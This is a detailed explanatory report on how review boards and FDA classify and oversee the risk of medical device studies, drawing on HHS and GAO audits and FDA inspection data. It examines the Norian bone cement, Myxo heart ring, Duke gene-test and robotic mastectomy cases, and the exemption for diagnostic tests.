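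The auditors found one useful comparison in Device B, an orthopedic implant that promotes bone growth between two bones. In September 1991, FDA approved an IDE application to study it in up to 240 subjects. Records from ten review boards showed that three had classed the study as nonsignificant-risk.

This error did no damage because FDA was already supervising the study, and some boards may therefore have treated the classification as a formality. But if they knew about FDA's approval, the device was also easier to classify than usual, since a sponsor normally applies for approval only when it considers the risk significant. Three errors out of ten is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the auditors did not choose the device at random.

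In interviews, many boards were unclear about what makes a study significant-risk. Some compared a device with products already on the market, the mistake FDA's pacemaker example warns against. Boards could ask FDA for help, but the HHS Office of Inspector General pointed out that a board will not ask if it believes its answer is correct.

According to the same audit, FDA, which makes the final decision on a device's risk, had also studied the accuracy of the boards' decisions. It found that nearly a quarter of the devices that boards had approved as nonsignificant-risk should have been significant-risk, which suggests that mistakes were common.

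The auditors gave no date, sample size or method for FDA's study. If FDA looked mainly at studies that had already caused concern, the figure would overstate the error rate for boards in general. The figure is also more than thirty years old, and FDA has since updated its guidance and examples. It is a reason to take the problem seriously, but not a reliable estimate of today's error rate.

### What boards learn after a study begins

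The auditors found larger problems in how boards followed the four studies. Device A was a prosthesis with a coating to promote bone growth, and FDA's approval limited each site to 75. One investigator reported 37 implanted components to the review board, and the manufacturer gave FDA the same number. The hospital's purchase orders showed 264, in 258 patients. The board relied on the investigator's report and kept renewing its approval of the study.

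Another investigator implanted 15 of the devices during six weeks when the board had suspended the study. An investigator for Device B moved to another city without telling the board, which found out when a subject came to a hospital clinic in pain. Two investigators for Device C, an eye device, sometimes asked for consent only after the operation. The auditors found at least one problem with board oversight or consent at 11 of the 20 sites they examined.

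The HHS Office of Inspector General chose its four case studies partly because it expected to find problems in them. FDA suggested one of the devices because it already suspected improper selling, and the auditors left out single-site studies because they expected less of it there. The office accepted that four case studies could not show how widespread the problems were.

Still, all four were significant-risk studies, in which sponsors must report to FDA as well as to the boards. In a nonsignificant-risk study, usually only the board receives progress reports, and the same people write them. A board that never compares those reports with purchase orders or shipping records could miss a similar discrepancy for years.

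FDA's commissioner responded that investigators and boards apparently needed better training. BioCentury's *Report card faults institutional review boards* (1995) noted that the auditors recommended no changes to FDA's policies. At the time, industry and some policy analysts wanted the government to rely more on review boards.

### Workload and expertise

For *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), staff of the HHS Office of Inspector General gathered information from about 75 boards, attended meetings, accompanied FDA inspectors and visited six large academic health centers. They concluded that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise."

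The number of new studies at the six centers had risen by an average of 42% in five years, while many boards' staffs and budgets had not grown. A typical recent meeting lasted about two and a half hours. On average, the agenda held 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 changes to existing studies and 21 reports of harm to subjects. That allowed an average of less than two minutes per item, or about eight minutes per new study if the board reviewed nothing else.

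Boards coped by assigning each study to one or two members, who read it closely and summarized it for the others. On some boards, the other members said little or nothing unless an assigned reviewer raised a concern. This is efficient for routine studies, but an assigned reviewer's mistake about a device can easily become the board's. Coast's approval of GAO's gel ten years later followed this pattern.

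Many boards also lacked the scientific knowledge to assess some of the research they received. They could hire consultants, but this cost money and slowed the review. The inspector general gave gene testing as an example but did not measure boards' knowledge of devices. In a 1995 survey of 172 university boards that the auditors cited, a quarter gave their members no training, and the great majority of institutions offered less than four hours.

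The Applied Research Ethics National Association and the national association of medical colleges objected that some of the language was alarmist and went further than the method justified. They also feared that closer checks on approved studies would damage trust between boards and researchers. Public Citizen thought the inspector general should have investigated further.

The objection about method was partly fair, because the staff had not audited individual boards or checked their decisions. The HHS Office of Inspector General explicitly did not claim that abuse of subjects was widespread, and it praised the many members doing their best in difficult conditions. But a crowded agenda could plausibly cause errors in risk determinations, because deciding whether a device study poses significant risk takes time and the sponsor has usually supplied a convenient answer.

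### How often FDA inspects

FDA inspects sponsors, investigators and review boards through its bioresearch monitoring program. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, estimates that FDA inspected just under 1% of trial sites in fiscal years 2000 to 2005.

FDA had no list of trial sites, so the auditors estimated the total. They multiplied the 15,268 applications FDA had received to test drugs and devices by 23, the average number of sites per trial in a random sample of 107 trials from the government's public registry. This gave about 350,000 sites, of which FDA had inspected 2,855. The sample's margin of error put the average between 15 and 31 sites per trial, so the share inspected could be from about 0.6% to 1.2%.

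This figure probably understates the share of device study sites that FDA inspected. At the time, the registry mainly listed drug trials for serious diseases, and device trials are often smaller. FDA's device center accounted for 896 of the inspections. If the center received 300 IDE applications a year, as FDA estimated in 2000, and each study had ten sites, FDA inspected about 5% of device sites. With 23 sites per study, it inspected about 2%.

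Both calculations leave out nonsignificant-risk studies, whose sponsors do not file applications. Counting those sites would lower the percentage by an unknown amount. Three quarters of the inspections were routine, and most of these checked data from trials that had already finished. These inspections can stop FDA from relying on bad data, but they come too late to protect the subjects of those trials.

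FDA replied that inspections are only one of its protections, and that it considers reviewing a study's protocol before the trial starts the most important step. This defense is reasonable for significant-risk studies, but it does not apply to nonsignificant-risk studies, because FDA normally does not see their protocols.

FDA inspected an average of 214 review boards a year in the same period, or at most about 6% of them. GAO later found that FDA averaged 133 board inspections a year from fiscal 2010 to 2021, each year reaching about 13% of the organizations that run boards under its oversight. The two percentages are not comparable because the 6% is a share of individual boards, and one organization can run several. Inspections fell from 195 in 2010 to 100 in 2019, and then to 20 in 2021 during the pandemic.

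Inspections of all kinds have since recovered. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that they rose from about 650 in fiscal 2021 to more than 1,000 in fiscal 2024, and again exceeded 1,000 in the part of fiscal 2025 it covered. These totals include drug research and laboratories as well as device studies, and inspections of investigators are the largest group. The totals do not measure how often FDA examines a board's risk determinations.

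### What an inspection can find

An FDA inspector who visits a review board reads its written procedures and up to 12 months of minutes, interviews staff and members, and reviews at most three research protocols. If a board oversees 200 studies and has misclassified 10 of them, an inspector who picks three at random has an 86% chance of missing all 10. Choosing only device studies would improve the odds of finding one, but the inspector would still have to reconsider the board's risk determination, which takes more expertise than checking that the minutes record it.

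Inspections are better at finding missing determinations than wrong ones. FDA's April 2009 warning letter to Coast cited a missing determination, which an inspector could have spotted by reading the board's minutes. The three boards that misjudged Device B had recorded a determination, so their paperwork might have passed inspection.

FDA found violations that called for official action in 68, or 4%, of its review board inspections from 2010 to 2021. The other 96% found no violations or less serious ones. The resulting warning letters and restrictions most often concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures. These results are good evidence that most of the inspected boards followed the main procedural rules, but weak evidence about the quality of their decisions.

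Another part of HHS, the Office for Human Research Protections, inspects institutions that do federally funded research. Its teams of 8 to 10 people review 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet. In the same 12 years, it found that boards had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because GAO counted only 29 of these inspections and the office applies different rules and categories from FDA's. Part of the gap may exist because the larger teams looked at more of each board's work.

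Device inspections have found serious violations more often than drug inspections. In the 2007 audit, the device center classified about 14% of its inspections of sponsors, investigators and boards as needing official action, compared with about 3% at the drug center. Different standards at the two centers may explain the gap. The drug center downgraded 68% of the cases that field inspectors had recommended for official action, while the device center downgraded 23%.

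The device center sent a warning letter in 71% of its serious cases. It rarely went back to check the results, making 36 follow-up visits after 1,048 inspections that had found violations of any kind. More recently, *FDA medical device inspections in 2025*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reported eight warning letters about IDEs or research monitoring by September 4, 2025, and seven by the same date in 2024. The count combines all violations in that category, so it does not show how many letters concerned risk determinations.

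These percentages cannot be generalized to all device research, because FDA does not choose which boards and investigators to inspect at random. It selects boards partly by how many studies they review, when it last visited and what it found. It often selects investigators because a company has submitted their data in a marketing application. Visiting places with past problems makes violations look more common than they are. But companies preparing an application have a strong reason to follow the rules, which could make violations look less common.

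The information FDA uses to select boards is unreliable. GAO found that 96 organizations had reported the same number of studies for every board they ran. One organization with eight boards had entered their combined total for each board, so its studies were counted eight times.

### Commercial boards and conflicts of interest

FDA found violations that called for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% for all boards and 10% for boards at private organizations other than hospitals and universities. The boards differed in many ways besides ownership, and FDA had not selected them at random, so these figures are limited evidence against commercial review.

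The boards differ more clearly in speed. In 1998, independent boards often finished a first review in little more than a week, while those at the academic centers rarely finished one within a month. A board can review quickly and carefully if it has enough staff and meets often. But sponsors can choose among boards, so an independent board that asks for more evidence or sends a study to FDA risks losing the sponsor's business.

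University and hospital boards have financial conflicts too. At one academic center that the HHS Office of Inspector General visited, research brought in nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the operating budget. Some hospitals put their review board in the office that sought research grants and contracts.

Boards try to control conflicts of interest by having members withdraw from reviews in which they have a stake. DeCausey, interviewed for *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research*, says boards should ask members about conflicts explicitly and train them to notice less obvious ones. These steps help when one member owns shares in a sponsor or works with an investigator, but they don't address a board's dependence on fees, which affects every member.

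The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) argued that private-equity ownership of review boards had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. This concern is reasonable because investors may press for faster growth. But federal agencies had not measured how well any type of board protects subjects, so they could not tell whether a change of owner had affected a board's decisions. FDA's device center does not keep a database of which boards review the studies it regulates.

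All the major independent review boards are accredited, and some told GAO that accreditation helped them follow the rules and learn from their peers. However, the accreditor examines policies and interviews staff but does not audit the boards' decisions. FDA officials said they had no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

### What became of the recommendations

Auditors have recommended many of the same reforms repeatedly. The table lists those most relevant to device studies.

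| Recommendation | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Register all review boards | Inspector general, 1998 and 2007 | FDA has required registration since July 2009 |
| Tell boards about FDA's action against investigators | Inspector general, 1998 | FDA was doing this by April 2000 |
| Tell boards about earlier reviews of a study | Inspector general, 1998 | FDA considered a rule and dropped it in January 2006 |
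| Assess each year whether FDA inspects enough boards | GAO, 2023 | FDA had partly done so by December 2025 |
| Correct the data on how many studies boards review | GAO, 2023 | HHS had partly done so by December 2025 |
| Examine ways to measure boards' effectiveness | GAO, 2023 | HHS held discussions but adopted no new measure |

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000), a follow-up to the 1998 audit, found that the government had carried out only two of the recommendations, although FDA had raised its routine board inspections from 213 in fiscal 1997 to 336 in fiscal 1999. One obstacle was the Common Rule, a set of research regulations shared by 17 federal departments and agencies, which must all agree to any change in it. FDA has its own regulations but tries to keep them consistent with the Common Rule.

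In 2007 the inspector general also recommended that FDA build a database of all clinical trials, and FDA agreed in principle. A complete database would have to include nonsignificant-risk device studies, which FDA still cannot list.

GAO's work led FDA to look more closely at how it chooses review boards to inspect. In May 2024, FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. Inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 visits a year, three times the current number. According to GAO, FDA therefore plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years and to set no fixed schedule for the others.

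This makes sense if the aim is to cover as much research as possible with limited staff. It may do less for device studies that physicians design and run at their own hospitals, because a university or hospital board often reviews those. FDA is also using remote assessments and exploring artificial intelligence tools to increase the number of inspections.

### The missing denominator

FDA cannot calculate how often review boards are wrong when they accept a study as nonsignificant-risk, because it has no count of the studies they accept this way and learns of only some of the errors.

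FDA found years ago that nearly a quarter of the studies that boards had approved as nonsignificant-risk were misclassified. The share of significant-risk studies that escape FDA's review also depends on how many studies boards approve as nonsignificant-risk. The table applies an error rate of one in four to three hypothetical totals and assumes that FDA also receives 288 applications a year, all for significant-risk studies.

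| Studies that boards accept as nonsignificant-risk each year | Studies wrongly accepted | Share of significant-risk studies that FDA does not review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 8% |
| 400 | 100 | 26% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 63% |

The error rate is the same in every row, but FDA misses a small minority of the dangerous studies in the first row and most of them in the last. A lower error rate would reduce all three percentages, but the total would still be uncertain.

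GAO suggested giving boards mock protocols as one way to measure their performance. This would suit risk determinations particularly well. Judging whether a board protects its subjects is hard because sponsors, investigators and hospitals also affect what happens to those subjects. Whether a study is significant-risk is a narrower question, and FDA can supply the official answer. FDA could send 100 boards the same 20 invented studies, including some borderline and some harmless ones, and count how often boards wrongly classified a study as significant-risk or as nonsignificant-risk.

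Boards that knew they were being tested might read more carefully than usual, and invented studies might be easier or harder than real ones. The results would still show which kinds of device confuse boards and whether independent boards do better or worse than hospital boards. To learn how many real studies boards misclassify, FDA would also need a sample of their actual decisions. It could get one without a new national registry by asking randomly selected registered boards for every device study they had approved as nonsignificant-risk in the past year.

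## Cases in which studies ran without the approval they needed

In the early 2000s, the maker of a bone cement knew that it needed an IDE and tested its product on patients without one. A few years later, a heart-device company decided that a new implant was only a minor change to an old one and that it therefore did not need to go to FDA. Researchers at Duke University chose cancer patients' drugs using genetic tests whose published results outside statisticians could not reproduce. More recently, surgeons allegedly studied robotic mastectomy without applying to FDA. Only the bone cement case ended in criminal convictions, and it is less certain that anyone broke the IDE rules in the other three.

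### Norian bone cement

Norian is a calcium phosphate cement that hardens inside damaged bone and gradually turns into bone. In 1999, Synthes, a large maker of orthopedic implants, bought the company that produced Norian and hoped to sell the cement for compression fractures of the spine. Osteoporosis causes about 700,000 of these fractures a year in the United States. Some surgeons were already treating them by injecting an acrylic cement.

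FDA cleared one version, Norian SRS, as a bone filler in December 2001, but only for gaps that did not affect the stability of the bone. The label included an instruction to surgeons not to mix it with anything. A year later FDA cleared Norian XR, which contained barium sulfate to make it easier to see on X-rays. FDA insisted that the XR label carry the warning "not intended for treatment of vertebral compression fractures."

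In November 2001, Synthes's spine division told senior managers that an IDE study and the marketing approval to follow would take 36 months and cost at least $1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Guilty Plea Memorandum* (July 2009). The chief executive directed the company to run a "test market" instead, and Synthes never argued that a spinal study would be nonsignificant-risk. The minutes record a plan to "get a few sites to perform 60-80 procedures and help them publish," as Kimes (2012) reported in *Bad to the bone*, for Fortune.

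From late summer 2002, Synthes taught selected surgeons to mix SRS with barium sulfate and inject it into fractured vertebrae. A year later it began training surgeons to use XR in the same way. To reorder XR, sales staff had to fill in a form about each operation, including the age of the fracture and the number of vertebrae treated. A surgeon may decide to use a cleared product for an unapproved purpose, but the test market was a clinical study because Synthes recruited the surgeons, trained them and collected their results to find out whether the risk was too high.

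Surgeons at the University of Washington warned the company in mid-2002 that small amounts of the cement could produce large blood clots. When they injected the cement into a pig's vein, the animal died in less than 30 seconds. A medical consultant wrote that the plan amounted to "human experimentation." By July 2003, managers knew of three serious reactions, including one death, in about 34 spinal operations with Norian products, but they decided to continue. The rate of serious reactions was 9%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 24%.

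Synthes did not take the study to review boards either. After a second patient died in September 2003, a surgeon told the company that it had to approach the board at every participating hospital because it was collecting information about the operations. Synthes continued the test market. Two months later, an internal proposal recommended applying for an IDE, but nobody sent it to FDA.

A third patient died in January 2004. All three had died on the operating table after their blood pressure suddenly fell. The families of the first two patients did not request autopsies. The third patient's autopsy found foreign material in small blood vessels in the lungs, but prolonged resuscitation made the result inconclusive. Kimes counted at least five deaths during spinal surgery with Norian, including one in 2009. Synthes told Orthopedics This Week that there was no conclusive evidence that its product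 had contributed to the three deaths in the indictment, and that prosecutors had given a distorted picture.

Synthes had reported to FDA two patients whose blood pressure collapsed in 2001, and it reported the second and third deaths in vague terms. The University of Washington surgeons had also reported some of their laboratory findings to FDA. But FDA did not learn from these reports that the company was organizing the operations. After the third death, Synthes chose not to recall XR. A recall would have required the company to give FDA the details of all three deaths. FDA sent an inspector in May 2004, after a tip about improper marketing, and several employees made false statements to him.

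Norian and Synthes agreed to plead guilty in October 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Medical Device Maker Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2010). Norian admitted a felony conspiracy and 110 misdemeanors, and Synthes admitted one misdemeanor. They paid about $23.2 million, the most the law allowed, and Synthes had to sell Norian.

Four executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor and paid a $100,000 fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011) records that Michael Huggins and Thomas Higgins each received nine months in prison and John Walsh received five. Richard Bohner later received eight months.

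Prosecutors did not have to prove that the executives knew about the crime, only that they had the authority to prevent or correct it. Their lawyers complained that the men had accepted this general responsibility, but prosecutors then treated them as participants. The judge sided with the prosecution and wrote that Higgins had "personally participated in an elaborate, carefully implemented scheme," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge reaffirms 9-month sentence of Synthes executive* (2011). Bohner's lawyer blamed the chief executive, whom prosecutors never charged and who declined to discuss the central issues with Kimes. The four men's roles differed. Walsh joined Synthes in 2003, after it had chosen the test market. In January of that year, Bohner had urged colleagues to tell the sales force not to promote XR for unapproved uses.

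The fines alone might not have deterred the company. In early 2003, employees forecast annual Norian revenue of at least $20 million by 2005, with an after-tax profit margin of 50%. At that rate, a three-year delay would cost about $30 million in profit, more than the companies paid in penalties. The comparison is rough, because sales would have started lower and the penalties do not include legal costs or lawsuits by patients' families. But it may help explain why the prison sentences alarmed the industry more than the fine did.

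### The Myxo heart ring

An annuloplasty ring is a small frame that a surgeon sews around a leaking heart valve to help it close. Patrick McCarthy, a heart surgeon at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, had for years been bending existing rings to suit patients with one kind of valve disease. He suggested that the manufacturer Edwards Lifesciences make a ring already bent to that shape. Edwards began supplying the new ring, called the Myxo, in March 2006.

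Nobody asked whether a study of the Myxo ring would pose a significant risk, because Edwards had decided that the ring was a marketed product. Under FDA guidance from 1997, a manufacturer could decide for itself whether a change to a cleared device was too minor to need a new 510(k). Edwards concluded that the Myxo was a minor modification of its GeoForm ring, which FDA had cleared in 2003. It explained its reasons in a document of more than 300 pages, which it kept in its own files, as the guidance allowed. This procedure resembles the one for nonsignificant-risk studies, except that no review board checks the company's decision.

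The hospital relied on the manufacturer. *Obermeier v. Northwestern Memorial Hospital* (2019), a decision of the Appellate Court of Illinois, describes the testimony at the trial of a patient's lawsuit. The research manager of the hospital's heart institute testified that investigational devices always arrived through her unit with conspicuous labels, whereas the Myxo came through ordinary commercial channels. McCarthy testified that he knew nothing about how Edwards had obtained clearance, and an Edwards manager confirmed that they had never discussed it.

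McCarthy asked Northwestern's review board to approve a study of valve disease in patients who had agreed to join a registry of heart operations, and the board waived any further consent. McCarthy's published paper on the ring appears to have come from that protocol, according to TCTMD's *Years Later, Myxo Ring Controversy Heads to Courts* (2016). The hospital's witnesses described the paper as a review of existing records, in which surgeons had already chosen each patient's treatment. On that view, the board had no reason to make a risk determination.

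Nalini Rajamannan, a cardiologist at Northwestern, believed that McCarthy was running a clinical trial of an unapproved device, and she raised her concerns with lawyers for the doctors' group in July 2007. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley seeks answers about the use of a heart device* (2008) quotes a letter in which the university's research integrity office later concluded that implanting the ring was "not research." Rajamannan writes in *The Myxo File* that Northwestern's board never verified the ring's FDA status, and that FDA first learned the ring was on sale when she and a patient reported it in July 2008. She is a partisan source who filed a whistleblower suit seeking damages and published 13 e-books about the ring.

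FDA decided that Edwards should have filed a 510(k). Edwards recalled the ring in late 2008 and filed the 510(k). The agency cleared the ring under a new name in April 2009, without requiring a clinical trial. *FDA clears Myxo ETlogix valve ring under new name* (Wood, 2009) reported an FDA spokesperson's statement that the company had made "an honest attempt" to follow the guidance and would face no sanctions. She also said the board had no substantial role, because both the university and the company believed the ring was cleared. William Maisel, a Boston physician who was not involved, thought the outcome showed manufacturers that they would face no significant penalty for failing to apply.

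The evidence of harm is disputed. Maureen Obermeier, who received a Myxo ring in November 2006, said it had caused a heart attack during surgery and later heart failure. Rajamannan, who testified for her, suggested that the ring's shape had narrowed an artery or that a stitch had blocked it, but acknowledged that a stitch can be misplaced with any such ring. The FDA found the Myxo at least as safe and effective as other rings. In 2016 a jury rejected Obermeier's claims against McCarthy and the hospital. Northwestern said the verdict showed that the claims had no merit, according to TCTMD's *Northwestern Memorial Hospital and Star CV Surgeon Found Not Guilty*.

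The verdict did not settle whether the ring had needed an IDE. The jury decided claims of negligence and lack of informed consent under Illinois law and did not separately address the ring's regulatory status. If FDA was right that Edwards needed a new 510(k), the company could not lawfully have sold the ring in 2006, whatever McCarthy did with his patients' records. Without clearance, the usual lawful way to use the ring in patients would have been a study under the IDE rules. That study would almost certainly have needed FDA's approval, because an implant sewn into the heart during open-heart surgery has an obvious potential for serious harm.

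The first decision about the ring's status also affected the hospital's legal duties. In an earlier Illinois case, a surgeon had removed the paragraph about research from the consent form for a lens study, and the courts held that the hospital could be liable because it had undertaken to oversee the study. The Appellate Court of Illinois distinguished Obermeier's case because Northwestern had never believed the ring was investigational and so had never undertaken that duty. A hospital that accepts a manufacturer's word about a device's status may therefore have less responsibility for consent than one that recognizes a study and reviews it.

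### Duke University's gene-expression trials

In 2007 and 2008, Duke University opened three trials of tests that used gene activity in a tumor to predict which chemotherapy would work. One trial enrolled women with breast cancer, and two enrolled patients with lung cancer. The sponsors included Duke, the Department of Defense, the National Cancer Institute and the drug company Eli Lilly. By July 2010, the trials had enrolled 127 of a planned 467 patients, according to the Institute of Medicine's report *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012).

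The researchers built the tests from laboratory data on cancer cells and published them in leading journals. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, tried to reproduce the results because colleagues wanted to use the method. They found basic errors, including gene lists shifted by one row. In a figure for one test, the labels for sensitive and resistant cells were reversed. Baggerly and Coombes corresponded with the Duke researchers from November 2006 to June 2007 without resolving the problems. Two of the three trials opened after that correspondence ended.

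The Duke researchers published a reply to the criticism. Joseph Nevins, who helped found the university's genomics program, told the Institute's committee that the team had installed quality controls and an automated system for the calculations. He also said the laboratory was registered under the federal program for clinical laboratories when the team tested its performance. But a laboratory can register by applying, before any inspector has checked its work, and this one earned full certification only during the trials.

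The committee found more fundamental problems. The researchers had not "locked down" the tests by fixing every step of the calculation before measuring how well it worked. The Institute of Medicine also found no reported attempt to check the cisplatin test on lung tumors before a trial used it to guide lung cancer treatment. The published checks had used ovarian cancer cells and tumors.

The trials assigned patients with cancer to drugs based on the test results, so the tests closely fit FDA's definition of a significant-risk device. A sponsor could reasonably defend a useless test by pointing out that every patient still received an accepted chemotherapy, but that defense fails if the test is systematically wrong. Suppose that each of 100 patients would respond to only one of two drugs. With a test that is right 80% of the time, 80 patients would get the drug that works for them, compared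 with about 50 if the choice were made by coin toss. If someone reversed the test's labels, only 20 would get it.

The Institute of Medicine treated the events at Duke as evidence that existing safeguards could easily fall short. According to slides from the National Academies, it recommended that investigators planning such trials contact FDA early about the IDE process, and that they not change a test during a trial without amending the protocol and consulting the agency. Raising the IDE question at the start of a trial means the answer could still protect patients. The recommendations do not establish which category Duke's board should have chosen in 2007.

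Journals and outside scientists made the doubts public. Duke suspended the breast cancer trial in October 2009 and restarted it four months later. In July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute about the tests. The breast cancer trial stopped again that month, and by February 2011 all three trials had ended. The researchers retracted several of the papers behind the tests, including the main one, because they could not reproduce crucial experiments.

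Nobody can easily tell which of the 127 patients, if any, did worse because of a test, since chemotherapy often fails even when doctors choose it well.

### Robot-assisted mastectomy

Surgical robots let a surgeon operate through small incisions by controlling instruments on mechanical arms. FDA has cleared them for several operations that cancer patients often have, including hysterectomy. Some surgeons also began using them to remove breasts to treat or prevent cancer. They hoped for less pain, scarring and blood loss than in conventional surgery.

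On February 28, 2019, FDA warned about using surgical robots for mastectomy and other cancer surgery. Surgeons and hospitals told Intuitive, a leading manufacturer, that they were confused about the warning's meaning and scope. FDA later clarified its position in questions and answers on its website.

In August 2021 the agency updated the warning. FDA's *Caution with Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices in Mastectomy* (2021) repeated that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of the robots for mastectomy, and added that the agency knew of allegations that researchers were conducting clinical studies without the FDA oversight "required for such significant risk studies." *FDA Issues Warning About Robotic Mastectomies, Other Cancer Surgeries*, an article for patients, reported the unapproved studies as fact, although the agency had mentioned only allegations.

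If the allegations were true, either a board had classified the studies wrongly or nobody had asked a board to classify them. The exemption for studies of marketed devices did not apply, because mastectomy was not a labeled use of the robot. Either mistake would be easy to make, since FDA has cleared the robot for other uses and the hospital may already own one that its surgeons use every week.

A board could also underestimate the risk by looking only at the operation. The most serious danger may be that the surgeon leaves behind breast tissue in which cancer later grows. A study that followed patients for 30 days could report small scars and few infections without detecting this. The danger is especially serious for a woman who has a preventive mastectomy, since she does not have cancer when she agrees to the operation. FDA's decision to call the studies significant-risk makes more sense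 if the agency was considering long-term survival as well as surgical complications.

### Where the decisions failed

The cases differ in who made the mistake, and in whether a better procedure for determining risk could have prevented it.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure | Could a better risk determination have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norian | Synthes called a clinical trial a "test market" | Deliberate evasion | No, because the company avoided the boards |
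| Myxo ring | Edwards wrongly treated the ring as a minor change, and the hospital relied on it | Honest misjudgment, in FDA's view, and a hospital and board that did not check | Only if someone also checked the ring's clearance |
| Duke | Researchers used tests with serious errors to choose treatment | Reliance on published but unsound research | Probably, if FDA had then examined the tests |
| Robotic mastectomy | Researchers allegedly studied an unapproved use of a cleared robot without FDA's approval | Possibly a belief that the IDE rules did not apply | Probably, if the boards knew that clearance covers only labeled uses |

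Synthes and Edwards never reached the question of significant risk. Synthes presented its study as marketing, and Edwards believed that it was selling a cleared product. Researchers using a robot that FDA has cleared could make a similar assumption. GAO's investigators exploited the same weakness when they gave Coast IRB a false clearance number. In these situations, a review board would first have to ask whether FDA has cleared the device for the use in the study. A clearer definition of "serious" or a longer list of examples would not have helped.

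This check is simple for a surgical robot, because the board can compare the operation with the uses on the label. It is harder for a device like the Myxo, for which Edwards gave the clearance number of the older GeoForm ring. Anyone who looked up the number would have found a different ring, but that alone would not have proved an error, because a device with only a minor modification doesn't have its own clearance number either. The board would have had to read the company's justification or ask FDA.

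At Duke, a risk determination would have helped only if it had brought in a reviewer who examined the science. In a 30-day review, FDA might not have found the shifted rows of genes, which two expert statisticians uncovered over several months. But its reviewers could have asked, without reproducing the analysis, whether the researchers had set the calculation in advance and whether they had tried the cisplatin test on lung tumors. The committee considered both omissions serious flaws.

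The determination procedure would not have stopped Synthes, because its managers knew the rules and chose to avoid them. Employees, consultants and surgeons recognized the danger or the legal problem long before FDA's inspector arrived, and most of them raised it with the company. An easy way to report such a scheme to FDA, with strong protection for those who used it, might have saved the second and third patients.

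### How the cases came to light

Regulators and the public learned about these cases mainly because individuals raised concerns. FDA sent an inspector to Synthes after a tip. A cardiologist and a patient reported the Myxo ring. Outside statisticians investigated the Duke tests for years, and FDA cited allegations in its 2021 warning about mastectomy. Required injury reports played a smaller part. FDA had received reports about Norian before the tip, and by December 2008 its public database held at least eight about the Myxo ring, but neither set is known to have prompted the agency to investigate.

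These cases also took a long time to discover. Synthes ran its test market for about 21 months before the inspection, and surgeons could buy the Myxo for 28 months before anyone told FDA about it. Duke's breast cancer trial enrolled patients for 18 months before its first suspension.

Visible harm mattered less in exposing these cases than one might expect. Three patients died on the operating table in the Norian case, but the tip was about marketing. At Duke there was no obvious injury to investigate. Baggerly and Coombes could find the errors because much of the data was public and the researchers had posted their computer code. They could not have checked the work of a company that kept its data and code private.

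Known cases therefore overrepresent studies with a determined insider, an injured patient who suspects the device, or published data. This bias affects both how many failures people hear about and which kinds. Suppose that over ten years, 10 unapproved studies cause sudden deaths in surgery and 100 lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment. If FDA discovers half of the first group and 2% of the second, it will know of 5 studies that caused deaths in surgery and 2 that led to the wrong treatment. Anyone judging by those cases would wrongly conclude that studies causing deaths in surgery were more common.

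## Diagnostic tests and medical software, where harm comes through a decision

A pacemaker or bone cement can injure a patient directly, but laboratory tests and diagnostic software usually cause harm only when someone acts on their results. The tests examine blood or tissue already removed from the body, and the software may examine only data. The risk category of such a study therefore depends mainly on what doctors, patients and parents will do with the results, which a review board can't learn by examining the device.

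For a wrong result to harm a subject, someone must rely on it, and relying on it must lead to an injury. The chance of harm is therefore

P(wrong result) × P(someone relies on it) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose a test is wrong for 5% of subjects, doctors follow half of the wrong results, and one in ten of those patients is seriously injured. The chance of serious injury is 0.25%, or 1 subject in 400. A board will struggle to find any of these numbers. The study may exist to measure the error rate, doctors' reliance on the result depends on their habits as well as on the protocol, and the injury depends on how good the other treatments are.

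FDA's guidance on laboratory tests, *In Vitro Diagnostic (IVD) Device Studies* (2010), gives boards some help in judging severity. A study is significant-risk if a misdiagnosis or wrong treatment could be life-threatening, or could permanently impair a body function or damage a body structure. FDA asks sponsors to consider both false positives, which can lead to invasive treatment or serious distress, and false negatives, which can delay treatment or let an infection spread. The infection may reach people outside the study, although the definition of significant risk mentions only subjects. Like the rule, the guidance sets no minimum probability of harm.

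### The exemption for diagnostic tests

Many diagnostic studies don't need a risk determination because section 812.2(c)(3) exempts them. To qualify under the current text (eCFR, *§ 812.2 Applicability*), the sponsor must follow the labeling rules for investigational tests, and the testing must meet four other conditions.

The testing must be noninvasive. A device fails this condition if it is designed to pierce the skin or a mucous membrane, or to go beyond certain points in the ear, nose, mouth and other openings. The definition makes an exception for ordinary blood draws and for samples left over from a patient's care; hardly any blood test could qualify otherwise.

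The testing must not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk. FDA's examples are a biopsy of a major organ, general anesthesia, and a line placed in an artery or large vein. A sponsor claiming the exemption must therefore still decide whether the sampling presents significant risk, and the device rules do not require a board to check that decision.

The testing must not introduce energy into the subject by design or intention. A new X-ray machine would fail this condition. Software that reads X-rays already taken for a patient's ordinary care would appear to pass, because it adds no radiation.

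Finally, nobody may use the test as a diagnostic procedure unless another medically established product or procedure confirms the diagnosis. Under FDA's strict interpretation, investigators must base treatment decisions for every subject on the established method, and the experimental result should not influence care before that method gives a result. If doctors start treatment on Monday because of the new test and confirm the diagnosis on Friday, the study isn't exempt, even if they confirm every result.

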